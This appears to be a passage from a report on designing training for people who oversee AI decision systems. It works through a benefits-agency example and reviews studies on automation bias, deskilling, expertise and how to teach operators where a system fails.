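With the interviews and the file counts in hand, the designers can sort the officer's decisions. The table covers six of them.

| Decision | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the claimant had the 14 days' written notice that the law requires? | Rule | The law leaves no discretion, and a date check catches every breach |
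| Will the claimant's earnings exceed the limit in the next three months? | Rule: use the system's forecast | The officer has the same wage records and would probably weigh them less accurately |
| Did the claimant have a good reason for missing appointments? | Judgement | She can read letters and telephone people |
| Do two people at one address live as a couple? | Judgement | The system has only the address, while the legal test turns on how they run the household |
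| Could stopping the money put someone in danger, for example where a letter mentions suicide? | Escalate to a safeguarding specialist | She can spot the warning but has no training in assessing it |
| Why have twenty recommendations this morning given the same odd reason? | Escalate to the team that runs the system | She sees only her own files and can't repair a fault |

Many officers will want to use judgement on the forecast, but this is where the evidence on prediction gives them least reason to. The forecast can still miss recent facts. Wage records arrive late, for example, and a letter in the file may show that the claimant lost her job last week. The officer should then have the new fact entered and the forecast run again, rather than adjust the figure in her head, because people are better at gathering facts than at combining them.

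The designers can use the same reasoning to reduce the number of cases that need judgement. If hospital stays explain many of the missed appointments, the agency could seek a lawful way to add admissions to the system's data. The officer would then have fewer such cases to catch. Each such change alters the officer's job, so the designers have to repeat the sorting whenever the system changes.

The agency must also decide what happens to a claimant's payments while an escalated case is under review. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list a related problem with recruitment software. It is hard to define a "safe state" for a system that does not act in real time. A factory robot can stop, but a benefits agency that keeps paying to protect the claimant from going hungry may leave her with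 an overpayment to return. Managers should decide what to do before the system goes live, because an officer with a full queue can't decide it well.

Some decisions may fit nowhere in the table, because neither the system nor anyone at the agency has the necessary information. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight sometimes creates an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Training would only make the illusion more convincing. The agency should instead change the process or take the decision away from the system.

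### The design cycle

Hawley and colleagues adapt a cycle for building scenario-based training from work by the psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors. Its stages are easiest to follow through an example, here the judgement decision about missed appointments.

The job analysis produces a list of skills. For this decision, the skill is to notice when absences break a person's usual pattern and find out why before deciding. The designers turn this into a learning objective that names the conditions and the action: given a recommendation based on missed appointments, the officer checks the claimant's history and post, and tries to contact the claimant if either suggests a hidden reason.

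The exercise has to contain events that would prompt trainees to do what the objective requires. So the designers write a file with four years of good attendance, three missed appointments and two returned letters, and attach a confident recommendation to stop payment. They also need a file in which a claimant with a similar record has moved abroad and the recommendation is right. Otherwise, trainees would learn to reject the recommendation whenever they see missed appointments, which is another form of compliance.

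The next step is to define measures and standards, which trainers easily confuse. A performance measure describes a behaviour precisely enough for an evaluator to tell whether it happened, such as the officer opening the post before deciding. A standard defines what counts as good enough, for example that she tried at least two ways of reaching the claimant and that her decision fitted what she learned.

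If a trainee falls short, the trainer has to work out why. Gaube and colleagues offer a useful breakdown, although they wrote it for designing oversight and not for grading trainees. They treat monitoring as a search for signals, which succeeds only if the information is available and the operator detects it and interprets it correctly. A trainee who accepts the recommendation on the man in hospital may have had no access to the scanned post, may have had access but never opened it, or may have seen the returned letters without recognising that they mattered. The agency should fix her account in the first case, give her practice in searching files in the second, and teach her what returned post can mean in the third. A trainer who records only "wrong decision" will probably give the same lecture on automation bias in all three cases.

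The last stage is feedback, usually in a *debrief*, a structured discussion after the exercise about what the trainee decided, why, and what should change. Hawley and colleagues want trainees to get feedback immediately and have a chance to try the weak part again. The designers then use the results to decide which skills the next exercises should cover.

Like the Patriot crews, trainees also need a standard for the whole job as well as for its separate tasks. Hawley and colleagues recommend stating such standards as performance on benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. The benefits agency might write:

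> The officer reviews a benchmark set of 40 mixed, unlabelled recommendations in one working day. She does not stop any payment that a document on file or one phone call would have shown to be due, rejects no more than two correct recommendations, escalates every case outside her role, and records reasons that a colleague could follow and challenge.

The limit on wrong rejections stops an officer from passing by rejecting everything. The numbers are placeholders, and whether such a set can measure judgement is a question about testing. Hawley and colleagues present the cycle as sound practice drawn from the training literature, but they report no trial showing that operators trained this way catch more errors than those trained differently.

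### Checking for what is missing

An analysis that starts from the officer's decisions can overlook the conditions in which she makes them. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, the risks and what her interventions would do.
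- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions*: she means to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On that view, an agency can't fairly blame its officers for a wrongful stop if it gave them a reject button that someone downstream routinely ignores. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option.

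Training can help with all four conditions, in their view, but it cannot fix some of the faults at the benefits agency. The officer lacks causal power if payments stop at midnight whether or not she has finished. She lacks epistemic access if the agency gives her two minutes for each file, which leaves no time to telephone anybody. Her intentions may not fit the role if her manager also holds her to a savings target. Even a sensible demand for accountability can backfire. If officers must write a report when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, some will accept to avoid the report. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove that incentive.

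Boredom can also lead officers to override too often. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes overrule outputs to feel needed. They recommend varied work, some autonomy and feedback from the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, draws on the same research on work design. It argues that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have good intentions, though designers can't keep out someone who means to do harm.

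Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In *real-time oversight*, a person corrects single outputs, as the benefits officer does. *Systemic oversight* looks across many outputs for drift or unfairness and can lead to retraining or redesign, while *compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar made a similar distinction for recruitment software, between reviewing individual matches and monitoring the algorithm, because long-term discrimination is visible only across many cases. At the benefits agency, an officer may find every stopped payment defensible while the system sends her a disproportionate number of claimants with disabilities. Someone else, with different data and training, has to watch for this. The layers also reveal a gap in the sorting table, which sends the twenty odd recommendations to "the team that runs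 the system". Training the officer to escalate them won't help if no one on that team has the time or authority to act on them.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting an oversight scheme and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials suggest that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether oversight improved afterwards. The agreement among these works is also weaker support than it looks, because the 2026 framework came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, the seminar opened with a talk on the four conditions, and Markus Langer contributed to all three publications. They are useful as a checklist from experts who have thought about the problem together.

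### Whom to select

Sterz and colleagues name several personal qualities that should help overseers. The first is expertise in the task, since a doctor experienced in diagnosing a disease is more likely to know when a system is wrong. For the benefits agency, this favours people who have decided claims by hand. It also helps to be motivated and to have no conflicting duties, which rules out anyone whose bonus depends on closing cases.

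Sterz and colleagues also suggest conscientiousness, which covers self-discipline, orderliness and a tendency to follow plans and social norms. A conscientious officer will probably still open the scanned post on the three-hundredth file. But a candidate who scores highly because she likes following norms may also be the most faithful in carrying out a bad procedure. The researchers present these traits as plausible influences but do not show that people chosen for them catch more AI errors.

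The US Federal Aviation Administration found that trainee air traffic controllers who had spent time observing the work before their course progressed faster and dropped out less often. Adding a few weeks beside an experienced officer to the programme would give candidates the same start, and would let some discover that they dislike the work.

An agency hiring overseers could give applicants a few files that are each missing a fact, score whether they look for it, and score a structured interview as well. It should then combine the scores with a fixed formula, because in hiring, as elsewhere, formulas have consistently predicted better than overall impressions. A manager who wants to depart from the ranking should be able to name a relevant fact that the scores left out.

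## Teaching the task itself, and keeping the skill

Once the benefits agency has chosen its officers, it can teach them to decide claims, or only to review the system's recommendations. The review course would be much shorter, but an officer who has never decided a claim has little basis for questioning a recommendation. She can spot a misspelt name or contradictory dates, but to conclude that a claimant had a good reason for missing three appointments, she has to be able to work that out from the file herself.

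Some AI outputs take more skill to check than others. When software draws a box around a possible growth on a colonoscopy video, a trained doctor can quickly look at that patch of bowel again. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Perhaps the physicians could not tell when its answer was better than their own, but the trial did not test that explanation, and unskilled prompting might also account for the result.

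### When experience produces skill

Years in a job do not guarantee the ability to do it well. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders succeed by using it. They had expected to disagree about when an expert's intuition deserves trust, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are regular connections between what a person can observe and what is true or about to happen. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

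Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers used cognitive task analysis to identify the cues the nurses were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They later turned the cues into a course for new nurses. A share trader cannot acquire a comparable skill, however long she trades, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them.

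In some environments, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked", people learn false intuitions from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

Reviewing AI recommendations can easily become wicked in this sense. Suppose an officer accepts a recommendation to stop a man's payments while he is in hospital. He never appeals, so she hears nothing more and counts the decision as a good one. Telling trainees at once whether they agreed with the system would not fix this, because they would learn to predict the system, including its errors. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require feedback to be accurate as well as immediate.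 For an agency, that means training people on closed files where somebody later established the facts.

The officer is unlikely to notice the problem. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates a sound intuition from a bad one. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when that evidence is weak or repetitive. An officer who finds the same wrong address in three databases may feel very sure of it, even though two of the databases copied it from the third.

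People can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. A veteran officer who is excellent at judging missed appointments may be no better than a novice at telling whether two people live as a couple, so the agency should test her on each type of decision separately.

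### Practice, and situations outside the routine

Deliberate practice, the coached method that the laboratory tried with Patriot crews, is one way to provide the feedback. Psychologists disagree about how much of expertise it explains. Anders Ericsson, who developed the idea, argued that the amount of deliberate practice people have accumulated largely explains the differences between experts and everyone else. Critics who pooled many studies found that it explained a moderate share of the differences in games and music, and very little in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of those studies counted ordinary experience or unsupervised practice. Kahneman and Klein accept that the type of practice matters, but add that "talent surely matters" too, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

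This dispute is about why some people end up better than others. Practice could explain little of that difference and still improve every trainee, so the dispute matters less to a training course than it seems to. The critics' findings do give the agency a reason to measure what each officer can do after the course instead of counting her hours.

Practice on familiar cases builds *routine expertise*, which is skill in handling similar cases. *Adaptive expertise* is the ability to handle situations that the practised routines do not cover. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki drew this distinction in the 1980s and tied adaptive expertise to understanding why a procedure works.

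An officer who has learned only to telephone claimants when their letters are returned will see no reason to call during a postal strike, when no letters come back. She needs to understand that a returned letter matters because it shows that the claimant never got the notice. Then she'll realise that during a strike nobody may have got one. Klein considers the ability to recognise an anomalous situation a mark of genuine expertise. Operators need this ability more than most workers do because, as Bainbridge argued, they are left with the cases the machine's designers didn't foresee.

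### Does expertise protect?

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez's review covers in detail, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS. This standard scale rates how suspicious a breast image looks and guides the decision to do a biopsy. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had supplied. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

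| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images the AI had labelled wrongly. When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of one another. A hospital that tracked its radiologists' accuracy only while the AI was working well would therefore have little idea which of them could read images correctly when it was wrong.

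The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often bad advice misleads them in a clinic. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Experts may also be susceptible to bad advice from people. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

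Two studies from 2026 suggest a larger benefit from training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 trainee radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. The early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

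These residents probably seemed more resistant than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists because their task was easier to get right without help. They read written descriptions of the images, so they did not have to find the abnormality themselves. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, which an advanced resident would have trouble overlooking. The advanced group had both more years of training and the breast rotation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

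This study also complicates the case for teaching the task, because residents who read the findings correctly did not always act on them. When the estimate was wrong but residents still graded the case correctly, they chose the next step that fit the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 21 clinicians and medical trainees who decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each reviewed four case files, two of them with an AI tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, trainees made 0 of 4 decisions correctly and fully trained clinicians made 4 of 6. Those counts are small, and one of the two files on which the tool was wrong also contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. When the tool was right,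 the fully trained clinicians did slightly worse than the trainees (9 of 16 decisions correct, against 11 of 16). They may have been too sceptical of the tool, but with so few decisions the difference could also be chance.

Evidence from aviation suggests the opposite. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, and they warn against assuming that experience always reduces the bias. One possible reason is that an experienced pilot has seen the automation work for more years, and so feels less need to check it.

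Omission errors can occur even when people are well able to do the task. For Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response, and they knew that it sometimes missed things. On six occasions it said nothing. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. The students without the aid had no trouble seeing the events, so lack of skill can't explain why the others missed them. The others had stopped looking. (The aid was still worth having, since the students who used it responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall.)

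Something similar may happen to qualified specialists. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. So skill gives operators grounds for disagreeing with the machine, and seems to make them less likely to accept a bad suggestion. It protects them much less when the machine flags nothing, because they may never use it.

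### Losing a skill, and never acquiring it

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without the AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

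Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 unaided examinations. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other variables.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI, so other changes over those months, such as seasonal variation, could have caused the drop. Doctors may also have tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the patients examined without it. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have kept the skill but got out of the habit of using it, because they were used to waiting for the box to appear and searched less carefully without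 it. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

Airlines have had automation for much longer. *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006) tested 110 experienced pilots in a training device with round dials. Pilots who tended to use the automated modes of modern aircraft flew less well by hand and were worse at cross-checking their instruments. Automation may not be the cause, since pilots who fly less well by hand may prefer to use it. Some may also have been out of practice with round dials rather than with flying.

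The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the automation available and assessing hand-flying separately from the reasoning that goes with it. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly held up, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble working out where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (Inside Science, 2014), a news report on the research, concludes that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking that lets them adapt to the unexpected. The researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost. But if reasoning does fade faster than physical skill, that is a problem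 for operators who review AI output, because most of their work is reasoning.

All these studies concern people who had already learned the job. A person who learns it with the AI always present may never acquire the skill, and an organisation could easily mistake one problem for the other. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them, and asks when she would lose her instinct for spotting a missing clause. A refresher course might restore it. Her junior colleague, who has never drafted a contract, needs the full training. The firm can measure the senior lawyer's decline against her earlier work, but it has no such record for the junior. The junior's reviews may look competent as long as the AI's drafts are good.

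The studies of residents and trainees provide little evidence on this second problem. They show that people early in training are vulnerable, but those people may well become skilled later. To find out whether constant access to AI prevents that, researchers would have to follow two groups of beginners for years, one learning with the AI and one without it.

### Ways to build and keep the skill

Organisations can combine several options. The most obvious is to teach trainees the task before they see the AI. At the benefits agency, new officers could decide a few hundred closed files by hand and compare each decision with the facts that emerged later. This satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, provided the files contain usable cues, and it gives the agency a baseline for each officer. The results for early-stage residents are another reason to delay the AI, although that study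 compared people at different stages of training and did not test whether a course works better when it introduces the AI late. The drawbacks are that training takes longer and trainees start later on learning how the system behaves.

A second option is to keep the AI but have the operator record her own decision before seeing the system's. Experimenters have studied this order as a guard against bad advice. It also gives the operator practice on every case and leaves a continuous record of what she can do unaided.

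In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) used this order with ten radiology residents. The residents graded mammograms alone, then reconsidered them four weeks later with the AI's output and their first grade in front of them. They changed the grade in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of those changes, 60.6% moved closer to the grade two experts had agreed on and 37.0% moved further away. No group looked a second time without the AI, so some of the changes may have come simply from looking again. The residents changed their grades most often where they had been unsure, revising 27.0% of grades when their initial confidence was 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6% when it was 5 out of 5. A trainer could use the record of changes and confidence ratings to choose the cases on which each resident needs more teaching.

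Deciding before seeing the system's recommendation takes time on every case, which may defeat the purpose of buying the system. It also works poorly in some jobs, because a remote driver rescuing a stopped shuttle gets no separate recommendation, and someone monitoring a queue can't sort every patient before the computer does.

Rotation moves people between overseeing the system and doing the work themselves. An officer might spend one month in four deciding appeals by hand. She would get the outcome feedback that reviewing lacks and see which of the system's errors her colleagues had missed. The posts have to use the same skill and last longer than the Army's postings did for Patriot crews. None of the studies described here tested rotation, so the case for it rests on the general need for practice and feedback.

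The last option is to schedule regular unaided work. The World Economic Forum article calls for institutions to require structured practice without the system, so that it does not depend on each person's good intentions. But the AI may be helping the people whose cases are used for practice. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reports, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A patient whose doctor switches it off to practise is less likely to have an adenoma found. The doctor could instead practise on recorded examinations, or examine the patient unaided and then have the AI check the video before the procedure ends. The benefits agency can use closed files, or hide the recommendation until the officer has decided and then compare the two before any payment stops.

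It is unclear how much unaided work is enough. Budzyń and colleagues did not test how many unaided colonoscopies would have prevented the fall in detection, or whether a few weeks without the AI would have reversed it. Casner's results suggest that the answer differs between skills, so a schedule that maintains a pilot's manual skills may not include enough practice to maintain her reasoning. An agency could start with a guess, say twenty files a month with the AI's recommendation hidden, and compare each officer's unaided accuracy with her own baseline. If her accuracy holds on missed appointments but falls on claimants who share an address, she needs more practice on those cases, even if her overall score still looks fine.

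## Teaching where the AI system fails

An officer who can decide claims unaided still doesn't have time to check every recommendation fully, so she has to choose which ones to examine closely. To choose, she needs to know the system as well as the task. In 2004 the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See argued that training should cover how reliable an automated system is, why it fails, and under what conditions. Patriot crews had learned little about why their system failed or under what conditions.

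### Why an average misleads

Suppose tests show that the benefits agency's system is right on 95% of files. It could be right on 99% of common files but only 59% of the rarest tenth, since 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95. Say the rare files are those with a recent letter from the claimant, which the system can't read. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the system would get 9 of the 900 common files wrong and 41 of the 100 with letters. An officer with time to recheck 100 files would come across about 5 errors if she picked files at random, and 41 if she picked the ones with letters.

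*Situation-specific trust* means expecting a system to be more reliable in some circumstances than in others. An officer who has it knows where to look for errors but still has to judge each file, since the system is right on most files with letters.

The lesson gives her the error rate so that she can decide how thoroughly to check a group of files, and the reason for the errors so that she can handle cases that nobody listed. If she knows that the system misses letters because it reads only three databases, she can work out that it also misses what a claimant told the front desk. The lesson also gives the condition under which the system fails, which has to be something she can see before she decides, such as "a letter dated within the last month" rather than "poor-quality data".

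Trust is also only part of what determines an officer's behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does. People may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer can know that files with letters are risky and still accept them near the end of the working day.

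### A warning that the system is sometimes wrong

A lesson can be as short as a warning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and had them judge its answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the questions beforehand, and it got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers also taught them to ask for specific facts before asking for the answer, to put each option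 to the model separately in a fresh conversation, and to ask for its detailed reasoning.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after using the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones. Of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong, participants answered 72 correctly. In 20 of those conversations, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's answers, pieced the right answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. The tactics therefore helped some people, but they would be little use when a model's wrong answers are consistent.

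Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It did make them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though that comparison was not planned. Telling participants about a possible bonus made no detectable difference.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of things to look up. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%, and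 two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened in the second group of recruits, who earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that confirming any of the model's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

Everyone who saw the AI's answers also received the warning, so the experiments can't show what effect it had. They do show that the warning was not enough for people to identify the quarter of answers that were wrong. This is unsurprising, because the warning gave people a reason to check the answers but didn't indicate which ones were likely to be wrong. Someone who knows only that a model gets 75% of two-option questions right should accept every answer. If she rejects a random quarter of them to allow for its errors, her score falls from 75% to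 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

People can sometimes supply that knowledge themselves. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a more encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model beat both the model and unassisted people. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers think many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models improve.

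### General lessons in AI literacy

A longer course might do better than a one-line warning. All participants in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what large language models (LLMs, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

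The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, with 44 physicians. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see unaltered recommendations and half to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

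| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

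The trial did not test whether the training worked, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of this training. Because the researchers planted the errors, even perfect knowledge of ChatGPT's usual weak spots might not have helped the physicians, who had to catch the errors by knowing medicine and checking.

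Another trial in Pakistan shows the benefits that trainees could miss if a course taught them only to distrust AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned trained physicians to use either an LLM alongside conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, in about the same time per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. In the earlier GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, access to the model barely raised scores. Training might explain the much larger gain among the LLM-trained physicians, but the two trials involved different physicians, and neither compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

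Students who have just had a lecture on AI's limitations may not notice when it misleads them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students such a lecture and then a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they apparently noticed its influence but couldn't tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy.

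The students who started out weakest gained most, although weak scorers tend to improve on a second attempt anyway. No group went without the lecture, so its effect is unknown here too. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a teacher-led debrief, which could at least show each student which way the AI had swayed her.

### Lists, examples and onboarding

General literacy lessons explain that LLMs make things up, but they can't cover the fact that the benefits officer's own system goes wrong on files with letters. A list of the system's known limits can, and it takes little work to produce because the provider usually supplies one. But providers write these lists to cover everything. An officer who reads that performance "may vary with incomplete records" doesn't learn how much it varies or which of today's files have incomplete records. Each entry needs an error rate and a visible sign that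 a file is affected.

Worked examples make the list concrete. A trainer shows a file that contains a letter, explains why the AI system's recommendation was wrong, and then shows another such file where the recommendation was right. Trainees may remember how many errors they saw but forget where the errors occurred.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to examples of this kind. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success.

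More failures led to lower bids, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, they should have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have doubted their own prompts, which would lower every bid. Still, bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's record implied a fall of 20. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) and people who saw it fail on complex ones (25 cents).

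The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off the tool more than failures on hard ones. Average bids don't show whether participants had learned which diagrams the tool got wrong. A trainer can check whether trainees have learned where a system fails by asking them to predict how often it will be right on each type of file.

*Onboarding* here means a structured introduction to one system before an operator starts using it. Researchers have been trying for some years to build these introductions from the AI model itself. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) explored "model-driven tutorials". In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues worked on plain-language rules for when people can rely on an AI system.

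At the benefits agency, the analysts would compare the system's recommendations on closed files with the established facts, group the files by features that an officer can see, and look for groups in which the system did unusually badly or well. Then they would write a rule for each group, such as "if there is a letter from the last month, read it before you accept the recommendation". Trainees would see several files from each group, predict whether each recommendation was right, and find out at once. They would also see similar files just outside the group, to learn when the rule no longer applies.

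The analysts may mistake a chance cluster of errors for a real weakness in the system. If they divided the files into 100 groups of 20, and the system's true accuracy were 95% in every group, one or two groups would still contain four or more errors by luck. So the analysts should test every rule on files they did not use to find it.

An organisation can also show overseers on screen how reliable the AI system's advice is likely to be in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from the averaged output of three LLMs from different families. That group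 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

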